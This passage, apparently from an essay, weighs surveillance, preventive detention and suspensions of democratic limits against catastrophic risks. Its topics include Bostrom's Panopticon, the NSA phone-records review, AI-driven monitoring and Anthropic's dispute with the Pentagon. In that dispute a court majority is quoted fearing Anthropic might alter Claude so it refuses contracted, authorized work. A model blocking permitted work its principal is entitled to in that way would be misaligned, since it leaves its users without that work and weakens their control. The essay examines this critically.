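| Checks | Innocent people still under suspicion | Attackers still under suspicion | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
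| One | about 8,000,000 | 7,920 | 80 |
| Two | about 8,000 | 7,841 | 159 |
| Three | about 8 | 7,762 | 238 |

After two checks, about half the people under suspicion are attackers. But each extra check clears some attackers, so three checks miss about three times as many as one. The state could instead give everyone two checks and act against anyone who failed either. It would then expect to miss fewer than one attacker, but it would suspect about 16 million innocent people.

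In practice, two programs' errors are rarely independent. One program might flag a chemistry teacher who buys solvents and reads about poisons, and a second program that examines the same purchases will probably flag the teacher too. If the second check wrongly flags 20 per cent of the people the first one wrongly flagged, 1.6 million innocent people remain flagged, or about 200 for each attacker. An attacker who knows how to evade one program may also evade the next. Another check helps most when it adds new evidence, such as a conversation with the suspect.

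Bostrom's design sends suspicious feeds to a human officer. The workload might be manageable. An officer who spent ten minutes on each feed could review 48 in an eight-hour shift, so 8 million flags a day would require about 167,000 officers on duty worldwide. Keeping them alert would be harder. About 999 of every 1,000 flagged feeds would be harmless, so an officer could dismiss them all without looking and almost always be right. In the version where a hundred citizens vote, they all see the same footage and could misread it in the same way.

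Engineers also have no past cases to learn from, because nobody has yet devastated civilization. They can measure a detector's false alarms by trying it on ordinary people. But to show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of attackers, they would need to test it on about 300 real attackers, and it would have to detect every one. They could hire actors, but the actors would behave as the engineers imagine attackers behave. No government could therefore verify the 99 per cent detection rate in the example before relying on it.

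### Jailing people for a 1 per cent risk

Bostrom writes that frightened states without universal monitoring might try preventive detention, jailing anyone who, according to "some set of unreliable indicators", had more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city, or worse. He is describing a possible reaction to disaster and does not recommend it.

At exactly 1 per cent, the state would jail 99 harmless people for each attacker, close to his ratio of a hundred innocent people per plotter. Under this rule, the state could not jail anyone on the imaginary detector's evidence alone, because a flagged person's risk is only 0.1 per cent. To raise someone's risk from one in a million to 1 per cent, the state would need evidence about 10,000 times as likely to come from an attacker as from a harmless person.

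The argument for detention is that a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, and imprisoning one person seems a small harm by comparison. Mistakes count very differently in criminal law. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Detaining everyone who poses a 1 per cent risk would imprison about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one.

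The legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner examine this conflict in *Preventive Justice* (2014). They accept that a state's duty to protect people from serious harm can occasionally justify detention. But they begin from a presumption of harmlessness, because they think a state should treat its citizens as responsible people who can choose not to do wrong. Someone who has committed a serious violent offence may lose the presumption. Even then, they argue, detention should be a last resort, with regular reviews and conditions that do not punish.

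On this view, a statistical profile is not enough to justify locking up a person with no such record. Some of the forty suspects in the recipe case may already have committed a crime by conspiring to kill, and the police could arrest them for that, but the others would keep the presumption.

Quarantine lends some support to the case for detention because it also confines people who have done nothing wrong. But doctors can test whether an infection has cleared, and nobody has a comparable test for whether a person has given up an intention or ever had one. Mistaken detentions are also hard to detect, because a prisoner who would never have attacked anyone has no chance to prove it. If the true risk were 0.01 per cent rather than 1 per cent, the state might never find out that it was holding about 10,000 harmless people for each attacker.

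Bostrom adds two milder versions in his notes. A state could bar weak suspects from the necessary equipment and materials, or require only people on a list of "heightened concern" to wear the Panopticon's tags. With the imaginary detector, about 8 million people would wear them instead of 8 billion. A state could tolerate more false alarms with these measures, but the measures would not restrain the 80 attackers missing from the list.

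### What bulk telephone records achieved

The United States has tried something closer to universal monitoring than most democracies have admitted to. In late 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting telephone records in bulk, at first on the President's authority alone and from May 2006 under secret court orders that relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks. The records covered most Americans' calls. They included the numbers involved and the time and length of each call, but not what anyone said, and the NSA kept them for five years.

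Before analysts could search the records for a telephone number, one of 22 officials had to find reasonable suspicion that it had links to terrorism. An analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with it, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those contacts. If each telephone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single suspicious number would lead to more than a million others.

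Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013. The most detailed assessment is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The Board, an independent, bipartisan agency with five members, had access to classified documents. The intelligence agencies had listed 54 cases in which Section 215 or a separate programme aimed at foreigners had "contributed to a success story". Twelve involved Section 215. The Board examined what the telephone records had added in each of the twelve, and whether requesting particular suspects' records would have worked as well. It sorted the benefits into seven categories, and a case could belong to more than one.

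| Possible benefit | Cases found |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects | 7 |
| Helping investigators prioritize urgent leads | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

The one newly identified suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist organization and was not planning an attack. The Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

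This is strong evidence against the programme, especially because the government had chosen the cases as examples of success. In theory, bulk collection was faster than asking telephone companies for records and reached further back, since the companies had to keep records for only 18 months. The Board saw little sign that these advantages had produced results investigators could not have got otherwise.

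The evidence is less informative about catastrophic attacks. A system that prevented one disaster in a century could easily record no successes in seven years and still be worth having. The Board also accepted that intelligence can be valuable without supplying the decisive clue. The NSA started from phone numbers it already suspected, so the review tested whether having everyone's records helps investigators follow a lead, not whether software can find attackers nobody suspects.

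The Board saw no evidence of deliberate abuse but considered the risk real, given how American officials had misused personal information in the twentieth century. It also concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the programme. Two of the five members disagreed with that legal conclusion, according to press coverage collected in PogoWasRight's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report says NSA bulk metadata collection*. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

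### How surveillance changes lawful behaviour

Surveillance can harm people it never flags, because they may avoid lawful activities that could look suspicious. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The Board expected the telephone programme to discourage sources from calling journalists and to make it harder for campaigners to speak confidentially with members and donors. It inferred this from people's incentives and did not measure the effect.

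Other researchers used Snowden's revelations as a natural experiment. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the method. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, used Google data and found that people afterwards searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with the US government.

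Neither study can show why a particular person stayed away, and other events in 2013 may explain part of the change. Still, two different kinds of data changed in ways consistent with a chilling effect. Reading about a terrorist group is lawful, and some of those readers were presumably trying to understand the news. Chilling effects may also make detection harder, because concealment becomes a less useful sign of guilt if harmless people start hiding their calls and searches.

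### Cheaper monitoring with AI

Until recently, mass monitoring needed many people to read what the state collected. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) described AI surveillance as greatly increasing states' knowledge of people within their borders and power over them. By 2026, American agencies were using AI in several kinds of monitoring.

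In March 2026, two advocacy groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), told a federal appeals court that government agencies buy large amounts of personal data from commercial brokers, including people's locations and browsing records (ACLU and CDT, *Unopposed Motion*, 2026, and attached brief). For example, the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search the data.

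The two groups write that AI can now take moments to process datasets that would once have taken dozens of analysts weeks or months. It can also link an anonymous location trail to a name. The border agency uses software to study drivers' travel patterns and pick out vehicles for agents to stop and search. The State Department uses AI to search social media for "alleged terrorist sympathies".

These examples come from opponents of the practice, who measure neither the savings nor the error rates, but they make Bostrom's supposed price of $140 per person seem less fanciful. Cheap checks are not necessarily accurate, though, and a state that runs twice as many equally accurate checks will get about twice as many false alarms. AI could reduce errors by combining independent kinds of evidence, but agencies would need to know how often it was wrong. Border agents who search a car quickly learn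 whether they found anything, whereas agencies looking for someone who might destroy civilization would almost never get such a clear answer.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought over whether a supplier could forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company's terms prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

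The company refused. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, its chief executive supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that some uses, including mass domestic surveillance, could undermine democratic values. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal.

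The administration and the technology company may both have opposed mass surveillance, but they could not agree on a contract. The ACLU and CDT argue that the word "lawful" permits too much, because agencies can legally buy data in bulk that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. The administration objected to a technology company having any say over military operations, so the dispute is partly about authority. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how the military works, but the company's refusal matters more if the law leaves large gaps.

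On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two statutes.

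The courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. The appeals court in Washington had declined in April to suspend the other designation, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. On September 25, it upheld that designation two to one.

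In *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Huamani (2026) quotes the court's majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design and so prevent the model from doing work that the department considered necessary and authorized by contract. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

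The September ruling concerned the department's power to exclude a supplier, not whether AI-run mass surveillance would be lawful or wise. It suggests that a supplier's contract terms are a weak protection against such surveillance, since the department can replace a company that refuses with one that agrees. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

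## Moral arguments for overriding democratic limits

Voters, legislators or judges might refuse to allow a surveillance system even if it reliably found attackers. A government that wanted to go ahead anyway would need a moral argument for overriding them.

### The argument in five premises

The general argument has five premises:

1. A danger threatens harm on a vast scale.
2. Democracies acting within their normal limits will not respond to it adequately.
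3. A measure that those limits forbid would substantially lower the risk.
4. No milder measure would lower it enough.
5. The gain from the measure exceeds its cost, including the rights it violates.

On this argument, a government may impose the measure despite democratic limits if all five premises are true. Anyone who rejects a single premise can therefore reject the conclusion. Few writers defend every premise. Bostrom, for example, argues at length for the first and the fourth but leaves the fifth open.

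In the recipe case, the ministers have good evidence for the first premise, but the second is less secure because frightened legislatures can act fast. The British House of Commons passed the Official Secrets Act of 1911 in a single day. The ministers would have to explain why they could not ask legislators, perhaps in a closed session, for the powers they want.

### Counting future lives

The largest estimates of what is at stake include people who have not been born. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would therefore save a hundred million lives in expectation. Bostrom called his assumptions conservative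 because they leave out space settlement and digital minds.

The calculation assumes that avoiding catastrophe now secures the whole billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that later centuries will bring new dangers, which people today can do little about. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century would have to stay below about two in a million. Ord puts the risk for the next hundred years at about one in six, roughly 100,000 times higher.

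Suppose every century carries a one-in-six risk of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about six centuries, counting this one. At the population Bostrom assumes, that is six billion lives. Cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ then saves 60 lives in expectation, rather than a hundred million.

Defenders of the larger figure can reply that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall very low and stay there. If there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that this happens and all 10¹⁶ lives follow, the same small reduction is worth at least 100,000 lives. The stakes then depend mostly on how much weight to give an optimistic guess about the distant future, which nobody has a good way to test.

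Dangers to people already alive do not raise this difficulty. A one-percentage-point cut in the chance of losing 15 per cent of the world's population would save an expected 12 million lives, without counting anyone unborn. For an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, the first premise is easy to defend unless the probability is tiny.

### When the probability is tiny

An action's expected value is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If governments simply maximize expected value, a large enough disaster can outweigh any certain harm, however unlikely the disaster is. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the claim that, for any probability *ε* above zero and any finite amount of value *v*, there is some larger amount *V* such that a chance *ε* of getting *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting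 *v* for certain.

Wilkinson illustrates this with a choice between two ways of spending $2,000. Malaria nets would certainly save one life. Research into an exotic form of computing would almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

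This kind of reasoning looks dangerous when governments use it. Suppose an official thinks a magazine has a one-in-a-trillion chance of eventually causing extinction. If extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ lives, that chance amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, which seems to outweigh the editor's freedom. Nobody could check the estimate, and the official could invent a similar one for almost any critic. The philosopher Alice Crary argues in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that longtermist reasoning would make preventing extinction important enough to "justify almost any means", including steps that killed millions in the near term. She grants that some longtermists oppose such steps, but thinks their theory gives them few safeguards. Barrett adds in *In Defence of Moderation* that nobody can be entirely sure infinite value is impossible, so a consistent fanatic should in practice do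 nothing but pursue tiny chances of it.

Wilkinson admits that fanaticism is counterintuitive but thinks the alternatives are worse. Most people would accept a very slightly lower chance of success in return for a much larger benefit. Each trade looks sensible, but a long enough series of them ends with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Anyone who wants to avoid that result has to refuse a trade that looks sensible. Wilkinson also distrusts intuitions about small probabilities, citing research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney, 2026) takes a middle position. It argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and excludes only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite.

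Even a convinced fanatic has less reason to close the magazine than the arithmetic suggests, because closing it also has some minute chance of causing extinction. The magazine might, for example, have published a warning that people needed. If the official cannot tell whether closing it or leaving it open is more likely to cause extinction, the calculation does not settle whether to close it. Wilkinson's thesis is about which gamble is better, not what a government may do to people, so someone can accept it and still deny that the state may jail an innocent editor.

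### Whether democracies will respond

Some evidence supports the second premise. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation beforehand. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians who want to win elections therefore have a reason to put off spending until after a disaster.

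Porter and Gibbons base an argument about justice on this kind of weakness. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents, religion or generation. Rawls called this imagined choice the original position, and he thought the parties to it would guarantee everyone an equal right to vote and hold office. He did not discuss existential risk, but Porter and Gibbons think the parties would care about it a great deal, because they might belong to any generation and would want earlier ones to have protected them.

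The parties would also know how democracies tend to go wrong. Voters have little reason to study politics or give up comforting false beliefs, because one vote almost never changes the result. Politicians prefer benefits that people will notice before the next election. These tendencies are especially harmful when a danger is distant, unlikely and technically complicated, as many existential risks are. Some other system might do better, so the parties would have a reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice. They could instead let societies experiment, for example by giving informed voters more influence or choosing legislators by lot.

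Porter and Gibbons compare the parties to a gambler who has to bet before he can study the horses. He sees a colt hobble past with three legs in casts. The other horses may be in worse condition, but he still has reason to doubt that the colt is the best bet in every race.

Porter and Gibbons make a narrow argument. They do not claim that democracy handles existential risk worse than any particular alternative. They keep all of Rawls's other guarantees, including liberty of conscience and fair equality of opportunity, and they allow unequal political power only if it benefits the people who have less of it. Their argument would not permit the ministers in the recipe case to search 60,000 homes or jail forty people without charge. They add that if other liberties also obstruct protection against existential risk, the parties may have reason to reject those too, but they do not develop this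 much more radical argument.

Porter and Gibbons answer several objections, including one based on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority can be more reliable than its individual members. If 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. Porter and Gibbons reply that voters influence one another and may be wrong more often than right about existential risk. If each has only a 45 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 0.1 per cent of the time. They add that in most elections no option on the ballot addresses existential risk.

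Another objection is that democracies could reform themselves, with ombudsmen for future generations, quotas for young legislators, or assemblies of randomly chosen citizens. Porter and Gibbons think most of these reforms would give the future more weight in politics without making decisions better informed. They consider random assemblies the most promising, but note that the proposals give these bodies mainly advisory powers. They respond to the charge that unequal political power insults people by arguing that judges who strike down laws also have more power than other citizens, and that Rawls did not think this denied anyone's equal moral status.

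The argument's greatest weakness is that it requires only doubt that democracy *always* minimizes existential risk. The same doubt applies to a free press, trial by jury, and almost any other guarantee, so it may count for very little against any of them. An experiment that takes votes away is also unusually hard to stop, because the people who lost their votes cannot vote to end it.

### Replacing consent with expertise

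The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that technology had given people the power to destroy the conditions of their own existence, and so a duty to ensure that genuine human life continues. He wanted decision-makers to give predictions of disaster more weight than hopeful ones. He also asked which form of government could impose the necessary sacrifices. He thought a well-intentioned, well-informed autocracy had an advantage, because its rulers could act without waiting for the consent of the people whose interests they were about to hurt. He wondered whether those rulers might also have to deceive the public.

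Jonas was comparing political systems, not proposing one, and he criticized Marxist utopianism in the same book. The historian Richard Wolin nonetheless attacked his sympathy for autocracy in *Heidegger's Children* (2001). Jonas's comparison is also lopsided, because it sets an ideal tyranny against real democracies. Real autocracies have done great environmental damage. Soviet planners, for example, diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton, and most of the sea dried up. And if genuine human life includes taking responsibility for one's own decisions, as Jonas believed, rulers who deceive the public for its own good could destroy part of what he wanted to save.

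Ross Mittiga makes a more careful case in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2022). He distinguishes foundational legitimacy, which a government has if it can keep its citizens safe, from contingent legitimacy, which depends on further standards such as democratic procedures and respect for individual rights. Mittiga thinks safety comes first, so a government may sometimes have to breach the other standards to protect its people, as many did during the COVID-19 pandemic. If climate change became a comparable threat, he thinks authoritarian measures could be legitimate too. These might include censoring climate disinformation, barring people with close ties to polluting industries from public office, and creating bodies that could overrule votes against carbon taxes. He presents this as a reason to act early, while governments can still avoid choosing between safety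 and these other standards.

Mittiga's ranking is plausible when a government must choose between safety and rights, but it does not show that authoritarian power would deliver safety. Dan Shahar had already argued in *Rejecting Eco-Authoritarianism, Again* (2015) that even someone very pessimistic about liberal democracy should not expect a government freed from its citizens' control to do better. Censorship is particularly risky because a government that can punish climate disinformation can also decide that a scientist's criticism of its climate policy is disinformation.

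### How democracies and autocracies handle disasters

The economist Amartya Sen observed that no independent democracy with a relatively free press has had a major famine. In China, tens of millions of people starved between 1958 and 1961 while local officials reported harvests that did not exist. Newspapers can expose such lies, and governments that face elections have a reason to take notice. Matthew Kahn's study of 73 countries, *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), found that democracies suffered fewer deaths from natural disasters. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that becoming democratic raises a country's income per person by about 20 per cent in the long run, and the extra income also helps the country prepare for disasters.

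Porter and Gibbons accept that today's democracies outperform today's autocracies. They doubt that voting is the reason, because many scholars credit liberal institutions instead. They also cite Stefan Wurster's finding that democracies adapt better only to environmental problems that are local or technically easy to solve. An untried liberal system without equal votes might therefore do better than democracy.

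This reply may protect their own proposal, but it weakens the case for emergency measures. If a free press and secure rights keep people alive, censorship and detention without charge remove that protection. The evidence from famines and storms is less certain to apply to the recipe case, because newspapers help when the public can safely know about the danger, and publishing the details of a recipe would help people to kill. No country has enough experience of secret threats on this scale to settle which system handles them better.

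### Surveillance and its milder alternatives

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), defend wider surveillance without proposing to abolish elections. They argue that harming people is much easier than helping them. Almost anyone with a car could kill several pedestrians, but few people ever get the chance to save as many. Technology increases the damage one person can do, while human moral psychology still suits life in small groups. As a long-term remedy, they want research into drugs or other treatments that might make people more altruistic and just. In the meantime, they argue, liberal states may have to watch their citizens more closely.

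Persson and Savulescu doubt that there is a moral right to privacy as such. On their view, the police would wrong a family by forcing open its door but not simply by learning what the family had bought. Even if Persson and Savulescu are right, people may have good reasons to limit surveillance, because being watched can harm them. Visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism dropped after Snowden's revelations, which suggests that surveillance can discourage people from reading about the news.

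In a separate 2012 paper, Savulescu and Persson imagine a "God Machine" that reads everyone's intentions and alters them only when someone is about to do something gravely wrong. A would-be murderer would change his mind. They were replying to the philosopher John Harris, who had argued that moral enhancement could take away the freedom to do wrong, and that there is no virtue in doing what one must. Savulescu and Persson answer that people would keep nearly all their freedom, and that losing the rest might be justified if it prevented terrible crimes. The imaginary machine never makes mistakes or serves a corrupt official, so the only question is whether its interference is justified. A real surveillance system would have both problems, so someone can accept the God Machine and still reject freedom tags.

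Real surveillance also has to be better than the next best option. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1.2 billion people, which makes 1.2 million expected deaths a year. Suppose also that checks on DNA orders and laboratory equipment would halve the risk, and that universal surveillance would remove 80 per cent of whatever risk remained. Surveillance would prevent 960,000 expected deaths a year on its own, but 480,000 if the checks were already in place.

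If each of those people would otherwise have lived another forty years, surveillance saves 19.2 million years of life for each year it runs. But if being watched all the time makes each year of life 1 per cent worse for 8 billion people, the loss equals 80 million years of life, and the fifth premise is false. The benefit and the harm are equal when the loss is about a quarter of 1 per cent, and nobody knows how to measure the harm that precisely. Counting future generations or the risk that surveillance leads to tyranny would also change the result.

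Some philosophers reject this kind of addition. T. M. Scanlon, for example, denies that small burdens on a great many people can add up to outweigh a very serious harm to one. His view makes surveillance easier to defend if its burdens really are small, but not detention, which puts a very heavy burden on each person the state locks up.

### Rights that give way at a threshold

Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Absolutists among them think no disaster could justify jailing an innocent person, while threshold deontologists think a disaster could if respecting that person's rights would allow enough harm. The legal philosopher Michael Moore compares this to a dam that holds back rising water until it pours over the top. More important rights can have higher thresholds, so a danger that justified searching a house might not justify torturing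 the person who lives there.

Larry Alexander objects in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any particular threshold is arbitrary. Suppose the state may jail an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 lives. It must then let 999 people die, but if one more person walks into the danger zone, it may jail the innocent person to save them all. It seems strange that someone's freedom could depend on a stranger's movements. Threshold deontologists can answer that the boundary is vague, like the one between a few grains of sand and a heap, and that there are clear cases on both sides. A billion deaths, for example, would be far above almost any threshold.

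Uncertainty causes more trouble for governments. A one-in-a-million chance that all 8 billion people will die amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If the state compares this figure with its threshold of 1,000, it may jail an innocent person to avert a disaster that almost certainly will not happen. Threshold deontologists who count expected deaths are open to much the same objection as fanatics. They can avoid it by also requiring the disaster to be likely, but then they have to say how likely. The ministers in the recipe case could probably meet this requirement because their analysts have good evidence of a specific plan, but a state could not meet it if it built the High-tech Panopticon to guard against a technology nobody had discovered.

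### Supreme emergency

The best-known use of a threshold comes from the ethics of war. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) considers Britain's decision to bomb German cities early in the Second World War, when it had few other ways to fight back and a Nazi victory seemed possible. Deliberately killing civilians is normally forbidden in war. Walzer hesitantly argues that a "supreme emergency" could justify it while the danger is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". He does not extend this argument to later bombing, such as the destruction of Dresden in 1945, when the Allies were close to winning.

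Critics accuse Walzer of allowing the reasoning he condemns in utilitarians and terrorists. In *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, Lund (2011) defends him by pointing out that the exemption covers only a nation that is fighting a just war and has no other way to avoid a morally disastrous defeat. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Jeremy Waldron considers whether the idea is neutral, meaning that a country's enemies could use it too. That possibility is awkward for governments, because leaders on both sides of a war usually think their own cause is just and their defeat would be a disaster.

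According to Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, the philosopher Brian Orend believes that every available option in a supreme emergency is wrong. If Orend is right, an emergency does not lessen the wrong done to people who suffer from a measure. Ministers who jailed an innocent suspect to prevent a catastrophe would owe that person an apology and compensation even if they had no better choice.

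Walzer's requirement of imminence is met in the recipe case, where the group plans to publish in six days, but not by Bostrom's proposal to build a surveillance system years before anyone can see the danger. Bostrom could question the requirement itself. Imminence matters mainly because a government with plenty of time can usually find a milder solution. If the only effective protection takes ten years to build, the government has to start long before the danger is imminent.

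Walzer himself lets a country strike first without an imminent attack if it faces a "sufficient threat", meaning that an enemy clearly intends harm, is actively preparing it, and will become much more dangerous if the country waits. The group in the recipe case meets all three conditions, but a technology that may never exist meets none, since nobody yet intends to use it or is preparing to. Relaxing the imminence requirement this far would therefore still not justify watching everyone.

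### Who decides, and why votes should be equal

The five premises leave open who judges whether they are true. Jonathan Sumption, a former justice of the UK Supreme Court, makes this his main objection in an interview with IAI, the website of the Institute of Art and Ideas. He asks how climate activists who think the danger justifies extreme measures can settle the matter with people who disagree, except by force. People who disagree about policy can still agree on a procedure for making decisions, and he thinks coercive laws are legitimate only if they come from such a procedure.

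Sumption accepts some emergency powers. He says Britain became a "temporary dictatorship" in the Second World War without ceasing to be a democracy, because the danger was extreme and the measures were temporary. He worries more about how states respond to lesser dangers, such as disease and financial crises, because a state asked to protect people from every misfortune will constantly coerce them. He accepts a moral duty to future generations but thinks nobody can foresee people's interests more than one or two generations ahead. If the law made that duty enforceable, judges would decide what future generations need, which he believes would destroy democracy.

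He concedes much of the second premise, however. Sumption told IAI that voters will not accept large cuts in consumption to limit climate change until catastrophe is so close that everyone agrees on drastic action. Until then, he sees only three options: doing nothing, finding solutions that don't require consuming less, or abandoning democracy. Waiting for everyone to agree could be fatal if a danger gives no warning shortly before it strikes. His argument is strongest against people who would bypass the legislature because they are sure they are right, and much weaker against a legislature that votes for strong measures early.

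Other philosophers think equal votes matter whatever decisions they lead to. Christiano, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that giving everyone an equal say is a way of publicly treating them as equals. The same principle supports liberal rights, so it limits majorities as well as ministers. On this view, a majority that voted to jail an unpopular minority without charge would exceed its authority.

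*One Person, at Least One Vote?* interprets equality differently. It argues that giving some citizens extra votes would not be fundamentally unjust on Rawls's theory, though people might resist it fiercely and politicians might abuse it. This lends some support to Porter and Gibbons's experiments, but not to taking away votes entirely.

Even if equal votes have value in themselves, that value may not outweigh a billion lives, and people killed in a catastrophe lose their vote too. Christiano's view matters most when less is at stake, for example when a measure would slightly lower a small risk and the government would rather not hold a vote. On his view, skipping the vote then wrongs people even if the measure turns out to be harmless.

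## Who may suspend the law, and on what terms

The ministers in the recipe case have six days and no legal power to search whole districts. Even if the searches would do more good than harm, somebody must have the authority to loosen the law. Political theorists have disagreed since ancient Rome about who that is.

### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic normally divided executive power between two consuls, each of whom could veto the other. Tribunes, who represented the common people, could block arbitrary acts by officials, and citizens could appeal to an assembly against a serious sentence. These limits made it hard to respond to a sudden war. If the Senate decided that ordinary officials could not handle a danger, it could propose a dictatorship, and a consul then named the dictator. According to Rossiter's *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the process rarely took more than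 two or three days, and a consul could not name himself.

A Roman dictator faced no vetoes or appeals. He could call every man in Rome into the army and execute people he judged a threat to the state. But he needed the Senate's consent to take money from the treasury, and he could not start an offensive war. His job was to defend the existing constitution, so he could not change it. He served for six months at most, never beyond the term of the officials who had named him, and custom required him to resign once his task was done. In the most famous example, which is partly legend, Cincinnatus left his plough, defeated the enemy, and went back to his farm after sixteen days.

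Rossiter counts about ninety dictatorships in three centuries and writes that nobody ever broke the six-month limit. The historian Mark Wilson disagrees in a 2021 book. *Dictator* (2022), a review of that book in Bryn Mawr Classical Review, reports that some dictators served longer, and that Wilson thinks the limit probably fell into disuse because dictators resigned when their task was complete. Only one dictator in 66 cases tried to stay beyond his mandate. If Wilson is right, having a clearly defined task did more to end dictatorships than the time limit did.

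The Romans also had advantages that a modern state may lack. Wilson thinks early dictators could not count on an army loyal to them personally. The office did not protect everyone equally, however. Rossiter finds four occasions when the ruling class clearly used it against the common people. The Romans stopped appointing dictators of this kind after 202 BC. Sulla and Caesar later revived the title, without a fixed term.

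In the recipe case, a Roman procedure would require the legislature to agree that there was an emergency, and the powers would normally go to someone outside the cabinet. Choosing that person might take half of the six days. The dictator could then order the searches and detentions, but would have to leave office by the end of the current government's term. Much would depend on how the legislature worded the task. A dictator could finish the task of finding the group and arresting its members, but not that of making sure nobody ever publishes the method, because nobody could be certain that no copy survived.

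### Locke's prerogative

The English philosopher John Locke thought the ordinary executive could handle an emergency without a special office. His *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gives the executive a power he calls prerogative, which is discretion to act for the public good where no law applies, and sometimes against the law. He argues that legislators cannot foresee everything, and that a large assembly is too slow and is not always in session. His example is a fire in a row of houses. The law forbids anyone to pull down an innocent man's house, but pulling it down may stop the fire from spreading.

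Prerogative covers only acts that serve the public good, and Locke expects the people to judge whether an act does. He thinks they will find this easy and will rarely complain about a ruler who means well. If they disagree with the ruler, there is "no judge on earth" to decide between them. The people may then "appeal to heaven", by which Locke means resisting by force, though he expects them to do so only when most of them feel the harm.

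The ministers could compare searching the 60,000 homes to pulling down the house next to the fire. But Locke lets the executive fill gaps in the law only until the legislature can conveniently meet. A modern legislature can meet the next day, so prerogative might cover the first night of searches but not the other five days. The people would also have trouble judging whether the searches were justified, because families in the two districts couldn't see the danger as Locke's neighbors can see a fire. They would see only the police.

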